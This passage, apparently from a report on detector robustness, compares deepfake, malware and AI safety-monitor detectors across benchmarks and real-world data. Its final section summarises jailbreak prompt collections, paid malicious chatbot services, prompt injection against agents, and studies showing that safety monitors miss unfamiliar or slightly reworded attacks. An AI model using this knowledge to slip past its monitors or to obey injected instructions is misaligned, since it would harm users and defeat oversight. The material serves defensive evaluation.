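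People recognised 61.3% of the commercial services' clips as fake, their lowest rate for any group. Their highest was 85.9%, for fakes from an older research benchmark. The machine detector caught at least 90% of the fakes in the commercial group and in seven of the other nine. It caught fewer from diffusion systems (84.7%) and from systems that build speech piece by piece, as a chatbot builds text (83.7%). This last group is mostly free software.

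A developer who picked test attacks by how convincing they sound would therefore have tested mostly the commercial services and learned little about the detector's weak points. But the result is only moderate evidence that commercial voices are easy to detect. Müller and Choong built the detector themselves and trained it partly on internal data, which may have included commercial voices. Müller also works for Resemble AI, one of the commercial services they name. The game also gave more plays to the fakes that people found difficult, so those clips count for more in the detector's averages.

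Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*, tested eight detectors against each of 17 voice generators separately. They assumed an attacker who uses open-source software, so their study doesn't compare free generators with commercial ones. Each detector's results varied dramatically with the generator's design, and no detector was reliable against all 17. Most earlier tests pooled the fakes from many generators into one set, which hid this variation.

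In that study, generators based on flow matching, a technique related to diffusion, were among those that consistently got past the best detectors. But Müller and Choong's detector caught over 90% of the flow-matching fakes it was tested on. The two studies used different detectors and different generators, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Free tools differ so much that a test comparing two or three of them with two or three commercial services could find a gap in either direction by chance.

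## Deepfake detectors tested on media collected from circulation

Media collected from circulation seldom come with a record of the tool that made them, so tests on them can't separate commercial tools from free ones. But the tests can show how well laboratory scores predict a detector's performance under the combined effects of new tools, editing and social media sites.

Chandra and colleagues built *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, the best-known collection, mostly from media on TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website that checked suspicious media for its users. Journalists and fact-checkers used the site from April 2024, and the general public from September. The researchers added X posts that users had flagged as possibly manipulated. They then removed duplicates and any images or videos without realistic faces. This left 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in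 52 languages.

Seven people labelled the media as real, fake or unknown. They searched for the original source or a fact-checker's article, and looked for signs of AI such as merged fingers or misspelled text. The researchers then dropped everything labelled unknown. When the team's leader rechecked a tenth of the items, the new label differed from the original for 7% to 9% of them, mostly because one of the labels was "unknown".

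### Nine free detectors before and after retraining

The table gives each detector's AUC on the test data from its original publication and on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. For the last column, the researchers retrained the detectors on 60% of *Deepfake-Eval-2024* and tested them on the rest.

| Detector | Medium | Original test data | *Deepfake-Eval-2024* | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
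| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Images | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Chandra and colleagues summarise the results as average falls in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The audio and image figures match their table, but the video scores give a fall of only about 41%. The latest version of the paper still has the higher figure. (It also gives two results for the retrained NPR, 0.73 in the main text and 0.55 in the appendix. The lower one fits the average gain of 4.5% that the paper reports for images.)

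Percentages understate these falls. A detector that goes from 1.00 to 0.50 has lost half its AUC but all its ability to tell fakes from real media. Eight of the nine detectors ended up close to guessing or below it. Their near-perfect scores on the original data did not predict this and were little help in choosing between detectors, since AASIST scored a perfect 1.00 there and then came last.

Retraining helped the audio detectors most. The image detectors hardly improved, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to the small number of images available for training. For audio and most of the video, then, the old designs could do much better with newer data.

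### What the detectors got wrong

The researchers looked for traits that made errors more likely and found that GenConViT and FTCN were 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, such as OpenAI's Sora, than on other videos. After retraining, the difference shrank to 5%, so the problem seems to be simply that the original training data lacked this kind of attack. This result is also the study's closest evidence about commercial tools, because the researchers recognised some of these videos by their watermarks.

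Partly altered videos remained difficult even after retraining. Accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mixed real and fake faces than on other videos, and still 17% lower after retraining. For videos with changes outside the face, such as an altered object or location, the gap grew from 17% to 35%, presumably because retraining helped more with the other videos. Most video detectors are built on the assumption that a fake is fake throughout and can be identified from the face, but the labellers counted an item as fake if any part of it was AI-made. Training on more examples may not be enough to fix a detector designed for a narrower task.

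The researchers could compare errors on audio only after retraining the detectors, because the original ones did badly on everything. The retrained detectors were 7% less accurate on languages other than English and 18% less accurate on clips with background music, where they also missed many more fakes. They were 35% less accurate on silent clips. The researchers had cut the recordings into four-second pieces, and a silent piece of a fake recording presumably still counted as fake, so some of those errors are weak evidence of how well the detectors work.

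These traits leave much of the drop in performance unexplained. Only about a third of the audio errors involved music, and 5% of the image errors involved text laid over the picture. The analysis also can't separate the effect of the tool that made a fake from the effect of music someone added to it.

### Commercial detectors and the choice of media

Chandra and colleagues also tested the December 2024 versions of 22 detection models from companies and other suppliers that worked with TrueMedia.org. Contracts prevented the researchers from saying which model got which result. The best video model had an accuracy of 78% and an AUC of 0.79, the best audio model 89% and 0.93, and the best image model 82% and 0.90. (The appendix lists another image model with an accuracy of 86% but a slightly lower AUC.) Commercial models were not always better than free ones. The third-best commercial video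 model had an AUC of 0.64, about the same as the free GenConViT before retraining.

The audio results are probably too favourable. When the labellers could not trace a recording to its source, they called it fake only if it had some audible or contextual oddity and at least two commercial detectors rated it as probably fake. An untraceable fake that those detectors missed therefore could not be labelled fake. The retrained free detectors may also have benefited by learning to imitate the commercial ones. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are correlated with existing detectors, and suggest that this is the likely reason the commercial detectors did well on audio.

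People often sent TrueMedia.org media they could not judge for themselves, so the collection probably has a disproportionate share of convincing fakes and odd-looking real items. A social media site that scans every upload would get many easier cases. But items that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for a detector. In the voice game described in the previous section, the fakes that fooled people most were not the ones the detector missed most.

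Dropping the "unknown" items has the opposite effect, because it removes fakes too good for anyone to confirm. Nobody has measured how far these two effects cancel out. The scores are good evidence of how detectors perform on media that a fact-checker might receive and be able to identify as real or fake, but weaker evidence of how they perform on other media in circulation.

### Compression, enhancement and captions

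A fake also changes after the tool makes it, as platforms compress it and people crop, caption or filter it. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025), Pirogov and Artemev tested how such changes affect six free detectors. Both researchers work for Sumsub, an identity-verification company that sells deepfake detection and so benefits if free detectors look weak.

The researchers made more than 500,000 fake images from public collections of photographs, although the title suggests that they collected fakes from circulation. They used SimSwap and Inswapper, two models behind various face-swapping apps. The table gives the AUC of three detectors on the SimSwap images. "Enhanced" means that the researchers ran the fakes through GPEN, a program for restoring damaged portraits.

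| Detector | Unaltered | JPEG compression | Shrunk to 128 pixels | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBI | 0.955 | 0.855 | 0.386 | 0.777 |
| CADDM | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| MAT | 0.797 | 0.881 | 0.830 | 0.763 |

SBI was the best detector on unaltered fakes but the worst of these three on shrunken ones. It detects the seams left when software blends one face into another picture, and shrinking probably removes them. Changing the tool also lowered SBI's AUC, to 0.759 on unaltered Inswapper images. That drop was about twice as large as the one from JPEG compression, but far smaller than the one from shrinking.

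MAT improved under compression. Pirogov and Artemev altered the fakes and compared them with unaltered real photographs, and they suggest that compression itself made some detectors more likely to classify an image as fake. The test therefore resembles an identity check where a fraudster processes a fake before submitting it, but it is a poor model of a social media site, which compresses real photographs too.

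Other common edits can also make detectors less accurate. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added watermarks, subtitles, scrolling comments and stickers to videos from older research datasets. Four detectors trained on one of these datasets were about 99% accurate on its unaltered videos, but only 66% accurate once the videos had watermarks. The detector LAA-Net was 69% accurate on clips from five social media platforms, compared with 99% on its usual benchmark. Adding the same kinds of overlays to the training data raised accuracy on real-world media by around 5%. Fakes from the commercial products HeyGen and Midjourney were easier to detect than those from several free face-swappers, so commercial products were not the main difficulty in this study either.

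### Political deepfakes

Further processing seems to affect detectors less when the media have already been processed in circulation. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, a collection of political media posted since 2018. When they compressed, blurred or rotated the files further, or changed their colour and brightness, most detectors' AUCs changed by no more than about 10%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the files had already lost whatever such processing removes. Many of the detectors also did little better than guessing before the changes, so their scores had little room to fall.

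Among the twelve academic detectors, the highest AUC was 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos. These detectors had been trained on fakes from many generators, so variety in the training data was not enough to ensure good performance. Three detectors from a US government research programme did worse.

Accuracy is misleading here because about 86% of the images and 82% of the videos are fake, so a program that called everything fake would be right that often. Only four of nine commercial image detectors and none of three commercial video detectors did better than that. The academic detector F3Net was 89% accurate on images, even though its published error rates imply that it labeled all 15 real images it processed as fake. The AUCs are also rough estimates because there are so few real images.

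Four commercial image detectors had AUCs of 0.94 or more, while the weakest had 0.39. Several of the companies advertised accuracies of 98% or 99%, but four of the tools tested were below 65%. Some of the errors may come from differing definitions of a fake. The instructions for the first round of labelling counted photoshopped images, memes and cartoons as fake, but a program that looks for traces of AI would not be expected to flag ordinary Photoshop edits. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* excluded most pictures of that kind, so the scores on the two collections are not directly comparable.

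General-purpose chatbots did surprisingly well. GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.97 on the images and 0.85 on the videos, higher than any of the specialised detectors. Lin and colleagues think that access to online information may help. News articles have often covered well-known political fakes, and a chatbot that finds one of these articles can identify the fake without detecting any flaw in the picture. Finding such coverage is useful to a fact-checker but wouldn't help with a fake too new to have been reported on.

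In the newer *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), all ten specialised visual detectors also had a lower AUC than their own averages on other benchmarks, by between 7 and 45 points. On average, they caught 28% of the AI-made images and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs, while general-purpose models caught 52% and wrongly flagged 6%.

### Good rankings with poor thresholds

Some detectors rank fakes above real media quite well and still miss most of the fakes. In Lin and colleagues' test, the commercial detector Hive had the best AUC of the three on video, 0.78, but caught only 34% of the fakes at the standard threshold. (The paper's discussion describes the other 66% as real videos that Hive called fake, but this does not fit the accuracy it reports.)

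In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with images. They hand-picked 79 fakes and 21 real photographs to be difficult, then ran 36 detectors on them. Many of the fakes came from consumer products, including face-swapping websites, HeyGen, Sora and the photo editor on Samsung phones. The table shows the five commercial detectors and DRCT, the free detector with the highest AUC.

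| Detector | AUC | Fakes caught | Real photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.98 | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 0.92 | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 0.90 | 30% | 0 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 0.89 | 84% | 2 of 21 |
| DRCT | 0.87 | 35% | 2 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 0.70 | 25% | 0 of 21 |

TruthScan and Reality Defender have similar AUCs, yet Reality Defender caught more than twice as many fakes. For most of the 36 detectors, AUC matched the quality of the yes-or-no decisions more closely. The correlation between the two was about 0.86, and the exceptions all made worse decisions than their AUCs would suggest.

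Deshmukh and colleagues converted every detector's output to a score from 0 to 1 and applied a threshold of 0.5, so they are not quite fair to the vendors when they blame this on the thresholds that the detectors ship with. TruthScan also returns its own verdict, which they did not use, and a customer who relied on it might have seen a different detection rate. The sample is also too small to estimate false positive rates precisely. A detector that flags none of 21 photographs could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 13%.

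Lin and colleagues doubt that most users can fix this by adjusting the threshold, because doing so takes a set of media already known to be real or fake, and people use a detector when they don't know. A good threshold may also stop working well as new kinds of fakes appear. A large platform with its own fact-checkers could probably adjust the threshold, so AUC is a better guide to what a platform can get out of a detector than to what a journalist will get from the detector's website.

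### A detector that keeps changing

If detectors fail because their training data are old, one answer is to keep training them. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe such a system, which their company, BitMind, sells. BitMind draws on an open competition in which some participants earn rewards for generating fakes that fool the current detectors, while others compete to submit the best detector. The company then develops the winning detectors further and periodically releases a new version.

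The April 2026 version of BitMind's detector had an AUC of 0.915 on the images in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* and 0.822 on the videos. The best commercial detectors of December 2024 scored 0.90 and 0.79, so the gain is modest given that BitMind's developers had 16 more months to study the fakes of 2024. Outside participants trained the detectors that BitMind builds on, and it is hard to rule out that some of them used the collection, which has been available to researchers on request since 2025.

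Miyachi and Uys report that their detector caught only 24% of the fakes when its threshold was set to flag 1% of real videos. Seven other detectors did worse in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026). They caught under 8% on average, even with thresholds set to flag 5% of real videos, whether the generators were open or closed.

A detector's score depends heavily on how researchers collect their media. The same BitMind detector had an AUC of at least 0.997 on WildRF, another set of images from social media. According to *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), WildRF's fakes came from hashtags such as #midjourney and #aigenerated, and its real photographs from hashtags such as #nofilter. The people who posted those fakes were not trying to deceive anyone. Photographs tagged #nofilter may also differ from AI art in subject and style, and a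 detector could use those differences to tell them apart. Both collections count as in-the-wild, but a score on WildRF is weak evidence of how well a detector would catch a fake meant to deceive.

BitMind's image detector did worse on some laboratory datasets than on media from circulation. Its AUC was 0.811 on FaceForensics++ and 0.674 on face images from DFDC, a research dataset from 2020. Miyachi and Uys say it did worse because it was trained mainly on newer kinds of fakes and because it examines the whole picture, while most face-swap detectors examine only the face. A separate BitMind model for videos of people reached 0.947 on DFDC, so the old fakes are not inherently difficult to detect. A developer who relied on the old datasets would have rejected the image detector, even though it is among the best on recent media.

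Miyachi and Uys also compared successive versions on media from generators that were absent from the oldest version's training data. The AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. The versions may differ in design as well as training data, so newer data may not explain the whole gain.

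## Malware detectors measured on users' computers

The packer experiments tested classifiers that read a program file without running it. Behavioural detectors judge a program by what it does when it runs, so packing hides less from them. In published tests, these detectors typically catch about 95% of malware while flagging 1% of harmless programs. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from real users' computers to test detectors based on three published designs, and the best one caught about 17% of malware. The paper also measured some of the causes of this drop separately.

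### How a program reaches a behavioural detector

Researchers usually run suspect programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does without letting it harm anyone. The record is called a trace, and in this study it lists actions such as creating a file, starting another program or changing the registry, where Windows keeps its settings.

A sandbox run takes too long for a product that has to decide while the user waits, so a detector on a user's computer works from the trace the program leaves there. By then the program has passed several faster checks. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order, as far as outsiders can infer it from what vendors publish. The product first compares the file with lists of known malware and known harmless software, which takes hundredths of a second. A classifier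 then examines the file without running it, in a fraction of a second. Only files still in doubt go on to behavioural analysis, which often takes several seconds.

### A million traces from real machines

Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues obtained the recordings from an antivirus company for *When Malware Changed Its Mind*. The company's software made them in 2018, when customers who had agreed to share data ran programs that its earlier checks could not classify. Kaya and colleagues used about a million of these recordings, from roughly 25,000 harmless programs and 900 malicious ones. They labelled a program as malware if more than five antivirus engines on VirusTotal detected it.

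For comparison, the researchers gathered traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs from two commercial sandboxes, one Chinese and one American. The programs came from public research collections of the same period. They trained the detectors on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones.

The recordings from users' machines are a harsh test because they contain only malware that one company's earlier checks had missed. Avllazagaj and colleagues also kept only runs in which the program ended normally, which seems to exclude any that the company's behavioural detector had stopped. A detector in real use would also encounter the excluded malware, and would probably catch a larger share overall than the study reports. The data don't include which packers or other products the attackers used, so the study can't show whether malware made with commercial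 tools was harder to detect than other malware.

### From 93% to 17%

The table gives results for the simplest of the three designs, which counts pairs of neighbouring words in a trace and did best on users' machines. The false positive rate is 1% in every row, and "one sandbox" refers to the Chinese one.

| Traces used for training | Traces used for testing | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| One sandbox | The same sandbox | 93.2% |
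| One sandbox | The same sandbox, with malware families in the proportions found on users' machines | 63.2% |
| One sandbox | The other sandbox | 63.5% |
| One sandbox | Users' machines | 16.7% |
| One sandbox, with the researchers' improvements | Users' machines | 21.6% |
| Users' machines | Users' machines | 49.5% |
| Users' machines, with the researchers' improvements | Users' machines | 51.8% |

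The researchers had too little malware to set some aside for choosing between versions of the detector, so they picked the versions that did best in the test on users' machines. The 16.7% figure is therefore slightly inflated. When they chose by sandbox results instead, the detector caught 95.0% of malware in the sandbox, matching the earlier papers, but only 11% to 14% on users' machines.

Only the mix of malware changes in the second row, and the detector's score falls by 30 points. Earlier checks had presumably stopped much of the better-known malware, leaving a larger share of obscure programs. Malware that antivirus engines could not assign to any family made up 24% of the malicious programs on users' machines but only 5% of those in the sandbox test. The detector caught just 38% of this unassigned malware even in the sandbox.

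Researchers often discard programs on which antivirus engines disagree, because the labels may be wrong, and this makes their test sets easier still. Engines disagreed on more than a quarter of the programs in the test on users' machines, with between 1 and 19 engines flagging each one. When Kaya and colleagues left these programs out, the detection rate of the detector trained on users' machines rose from 49.5% to 66.9%.

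They attribute the remaining fall, from 63.2% to 16.7%, to differences between sandboxes and users' machines. These differences probably explain much of it, because training on traces from users' machines raised the rate to 49.5%, even though the detector had only about 500 malicious programs to learn from, compared with 46,000 from the sandbox. But the malware on users' machines had got past earlier checks, so it may also have been harder to detect than sandbox malware of the same family.

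The harmless programs differed too. About 8% of those on users' machines were updates to Microsoft's antivirus software, which make sensitive changes to a computer. A detector trained on data from users' machines could barely tell these updates from malware, with an AUC of 0.63. With harmless programs like these, a detector needs a higher threshold to keep its false positive rate at 1%, so it detects less malware.

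The rates refer to one randomly chosen run of each program, usually from the first day anyone ran it. A company that receives reports from many machines could catch a program on one of them and then block it on the rest, so it might eventually stop far more than 17% of this malware. But the detectors had the complete trace of each run, and a product designed to stop malware before it does damage would have less data.

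### Signs of malware that exist only in a sandbox

Some patterns the detectors learned came from software that the sandboxes' operators had installed. In the Chinese sandbox, 9% of the programs in the training data interacted with the Sogou Explorer web browser, and all of them were malware. Most belonged to families that attach their code to other programs, and they interacted with the browser only because it was installed. In the American sandbox, interacting with Spotify or Python was likewise associated with malware. On users' machines, the few programs that interacted with any of the three were all harmless. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such spurious features, which help explain why a detector's performance fell by about 30 points when it was moved from one sandbox to the other.

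Another spurious feature was trace length. Some malware checks whether it is running in a sandbox and quits early if it is, leaving a very short trace. The detectors therefore learned to associate very short traces with malware. On users' machines, this check does not make malware quit, and very short traces were no more likely than others to come from malware.

This shortcut probably explains only a small part of the fall. About a fifth of the traces from users' machines had fewer than ten actions, and a sandbox-trained detector caught 15% of the malware among them, compared with 20% overall. If it had caught malware with short traces as often as other malware, the overall rate would have risen by only about one percentage point. The shortcut may lower detection more by giving high scores to harmless programs with short traces, which raises the threshold, but the researchers did not measure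 that effect.

The evidence that sandbox evasion caused the shortcut is also indirect. The researchers labeled a malware family likely evasive if its traces were shorter in the sandbox than on users' machines. In the sandbox, the detector caught 90% of the malware in these families and 83% in the others. On users' machines, it caught 20% in the likely evasive families and 23% in the others, but the likely evasive group had only 49 programs there, so the difference amounts to one or two programs.

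Users' machines also differ from one another. Avllazagaj and colleagues counted the actions in each run of a program and compared a fairly long run (the 75th percentile) with a fairly short one (the 25th). The median difference was 59 actions for malware and 8 for harmless programs. For example, the worm Ramnit performs many extra actions on some Windows 7 machines because it tries to gain administrator rights there. A detector trained on a single run may therefore miss the same program on another machine. Kaya and colleagues raised their detection rate from 43.0% to 49.5% by training on up to four runs of each program instead of one, but using up to 16 added almost nothing.

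### Improvements that a sandbox test would have hidden

The researchers first changed the mix of malware families in the sandbox-trained detector's training data to match the mix on users' machines, which raised its detection rate from 16.7% to 20.0%. They then trained it to treat traces of the same program from both sandboxes alike, so that it would rely less on the peculiarities of either sandbox. This raised the rate to 21.6%.

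For the detector trained on users' machines, the researchers used the same technique with traces from different machines. They also replaced its yes-or-no labels with degrees of confidence, based on how many antivirus engines had flagged a program. Together these changes raised the detection rate from 49.5% to 51.8%. The test contained only about 400 malicious programs, so the detector caught about nine more.

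A developer who tested only in the sandbox would have rejected the improved sandbox-trained detector. Kaya and colleagues report on their project page that it caught 69.0% of malware in the sandbox it was trained on, compared with 95.0% for another version. On users' machines, the improved detector caught about twice as much malware as that version. Detectors trained on users' machines did even worse in the sandboxes, catching between 9% and 21%.

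Testing detectors in a second sandbox, kept out of training, usually gave a better indication of how they would rank on users' machines than testing them in the training sandbox. Kaya and colleagues trained more than 100 versions of each of the three designs on each sandbox and ranked them by detection rate. The correlation between rankings in the training sandbox and rankings on users' machines ranged from −0.46 to 0.84. For rankings in the other sandbox, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.75 and was higher in five of the six cases.

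### What a later layer has left to catch

If the first layer of a defence catches a share d₁ of attacks, and the second catches a share d₂ of those that the first missed, the whole defence catches

D = d₁ + (1 − d₁)d₂

The second layer's catch rate has to be measured on attacks that got past the first layer. Suppose each layer catches 95% of all attacks when tested separately. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would catch 99.75%. But if the second layer catches only 17% of what the first one misses, together they catch 95.85%, and nearly 17 times as many attacks get through.

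Tests of whole products can hide a weak last layer. The testing organisation AVLab gives its top certificate to products that block at least 99.6% of malware (*Recent Results in March 2026*, 2026). A product whose early layers caught 99.5% could reach that mark even if its last layer caught only one in five of the remaining attacks. The weakness would matter most against a commercial tool built to defeat the early layers. If a crypting service got all its customers' files past them, only the last layer could catch those files.

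As with Anthropic's two-stage monitor, a later layer can't catch what an earlier one never passes on. *FDM* (2026) describes a behavioural model on the user's machine that uploads a program to the vendor's cloud for closer analysis only if the program's score is high enough. The Android detector in *Don't Trust Us* (Massidda, Soi and Giacinto, 2026) settles most cases with a first classifier and sends only 6.7% of apps to a sandbox. Testing the sandbox stage on all apps would mostly test it on apps that it never receives in use.

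More recent data confirm that malware which gets past existing defences is also unusually hard for a new classifier to detect. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 6,315 malicious files from 2023 and 2024 that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal detected at first. A classifier that reads files without running them had an AUC of 0.997 on ordinary test files and 0.954 on these. The share of pairs in which a harmless file scored higher than a malicious one therefore rose from 0.3% to 4.6%.

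Joyce and colleagues put more weight on a measure close to the average precision used earlier for image detectors. The classifier's score on this measure fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.572 on the evasive malware. Part of that fall occurred because harmless files outnumbered the evasive malware by 48 to 1 but made up only half of the ordinary test set. However, the same classifier scored 0.899 on malware from families absent from its training data, even though harmless files outnumbered that malware by 112 to 1. Malware that had evaded other products was therefore harder to detect than malware from unfamiliar families.

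### Newer measurements in live products

The traces that Kaya and colleagues used are eight years old, and current detectors may do better. The researchers offer to test other people's detectors on the same traces, but the leaderboard on their project page lists only six entries, all their own.

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports newer results for an AI agent that Microsoft has deployed to investigate security incidents at customers' organisations. The agent raises an alert if it finds malicious activity that existing alerts don't cover. Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. This figure doesn't measure the detection rate, because it leaves out any attacks that the agent missed.

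To estimate how much the agent misses, Freitas and Gharib took ten complex incidents, removed all the alerts about one phase of each attack, and checked whether the agent could find the hidden activity from the remaining records. With a newer AI model than the one in the live test, the agent recovered about two-thirds of it. But the removed alerts came from Microsoft's existing detectors, so the test included only activity that those detectors had already caught. The agent may well find a smaller share of the activity that those detectors miss.

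## Jailbreak and prompt-attack classifiers tested on unfamiliar attacks

Safety monitors for chatbots and AI agents mostly classify text. An input filter reads a user's request before the main model answers it, and an output filter reads the answer before the user sees it. Other monitors, such as the first stage of Anthropic's two-stage design, read the main model's activations.

Some attackers ask directly for harmful material, while others use jailbreak prompts or prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user.

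Most public tests compare how well a monitor detects prompts like those in its training data with how well it detects less familiar ones. No public test seems to measure how well any monitor detects prompts from commercial attack tools, so the evidence about these tools is indirect.

### Paid services and shared prompts

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums. They found 14 paid services that offered a chatbot for tasks such as writing malware or phishing emails, and obtained nine of them. They also found 198 free chatbots of the same kind on two public hosting sites, Poe and FlowGPT.

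The researchers recovered 182 jailbreak prompts, but only three came from paid services. A test on the whole set would therefore consist almost entirely of free prompts.

Only three of the nine services relied on jailbreak prompts. Lin, Liao and colleagues class five others as using uncensored models, which answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. If a seller runs such a model on its own computers, no AI company can monitor the buyers' requests. But at least two of the five used older OpenAI models through OpenAI's interface, where OpenAI could have monitored the requests. Those requests may have been plainly harmful, and a monitor trained only to recognise jailbreaks could miss them.

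The services also changed quickly, so a test set of their prompts would soon have been out of date. By March 2024 only four of the nine still worked, and three of the others had stopped because OpenAI retired the models behind them.

People also share jailbreak prompts for free, and there is a much larger record of these. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 prompts posted from December 2022 to December 2023, mainly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 79% posted only one, but 28 kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days, much as a seller maintains a product.

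The researchers combined 55 of these prompts with forbidden questions, and GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the time. They then added three external filters, one at a time. The best, OpenAI's moderation service, lowered the success rate by 9.1 percentage points, stopping about 13% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. The other two lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9 points. Some questions asked for political, legal or financial help, which a harm filter may not be designed to block. But even on questions about physical harm, the best filter stopped only about a third of the attacks that had succeeded.

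A new version of GPT-3.5 in November 2023 cut the jailbreak prompts' average success rate from 67% to 10%. It also refused to do simple sums when they came with the same prompts, so Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves. When the researchers slightly altered the prompts' wording, the average success rate rose to between 27% and 39%. The safeguard seems to have recognised the original wording, much as a malware classifier may recognise a particular packer and fail when the packer changes.

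### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) of the security company Zenity measured how much a classifier's score depends on being trained on other prompts from the same dataset. Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a collection of 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main classifier was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a language model's activations.

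When the training and test sets both included prompts from every dataset, the probe had an AUC of 0.996 on Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin then left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. The AUC for all these tests together was 0.912, 8.4 points lower. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Part of this drop may be an artefact of the method. A different version of the probe scores each left-out dataset, and Fomin found that the best threshold varied widely between versions. Pooling scores on different scales can lower the AUC even if each version ranks its own prompts well.

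However, accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 points. In a dataset of only harmless office emails, the probe wrongly flagged about 1% of emails when it had trained on others from that dataset, and 17% when it hadn't. As with unfamiliar packers, an unfamiliar source can cause false alarms as well as missed attacks.

Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label a prompt correctly just by recognising its dataset. This is easy, since a classifier trained to name a prompt's dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Accuracy also dropped on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts, by an average of 12.5 points.

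To look for spurious features, Fomin used a tool that breaks the activations down into features that people can interpret more easily. Each feature has a weight w in a probe trained on all the datasets, and a weight w₋ᵢ in a probe trained without dataset i. The feature's retention r is the smallest ratio of the two:

r = minᵢ (w₋ᵢ / w)

A retention near 1 means the feature is about as useful whichever dataset is left out. A low retention means its weight depends heavily on one dataset, and a negative one means the feature switches from evidence of an attack to evidence of harmlessness, or the reverse. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5. The share was 44% for another language model, Gemma-3-27B. The 0.5 cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and other reasonable cutoffs give shares between 14% and 56%.

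These features do not fully explain the drop. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, and Fomin does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap. Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training sources also failed to close the gap, and the best of them raised average accuracy by 0.7 points.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) ran a similar test on a detector for attempts to make a chatbot reveal the hidden instructions its operator gave it. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks from the missing family, with no false positives. All four families have the same aim, so they may have a lot in common. The harmless prompts for training and testing also came from the same pool, so the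 detector could have scored perfectly just by recognising that pool. The result is still good evidence that a new attack method need not be hard to detect.

Detectors can also rank differently from one test to another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports how many prompt injections detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate on two benchmarks for AI agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench. The table shows five of the detectors.

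| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% |

Prismor did nearly as well as Wolf Defender on AgentDojo but caught about a sixth as many injections on τ-bench. PIGuard was the best detector on a third benchmark, BIPIA, but caught almost no injections on AgentDojo. Correlations between the detectors' rankings on different benchmarks ranged from 0.01 to 0.31, and none was statistically significant. However, two detectors led on both agent benchmarks (AgentDojo and τ-bench), so testing on a second benchmark can help a developer identify the more dependable detectors.

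### Ten monitors and 145 new prompts

In Young's test of ten monitors, Qwen3Guard-8B lost 57 points, the largest drop in this literature. Of the 1,445 prompts in the test, 145 were new, or about a tenth, which is consistent with the published overall scores.

The two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which make up 500 of the 1,300 familiar prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A monitor that lets nearly everything through will be right about the harmless prompts, so it will be more accurate on the familiar set even if it catches the same share of attacks in both.

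Young also gives each monitor's accuracy on all the harmful prompts together, which is enough to estimate its detection rate on each set. The last two columns of the table show these estimates as ranges, to allow for any outcome on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

| Monitor | Familiar prompts classified correctly | New prompts classified correctly | Familiar attacks caught | New attacks caught |
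|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
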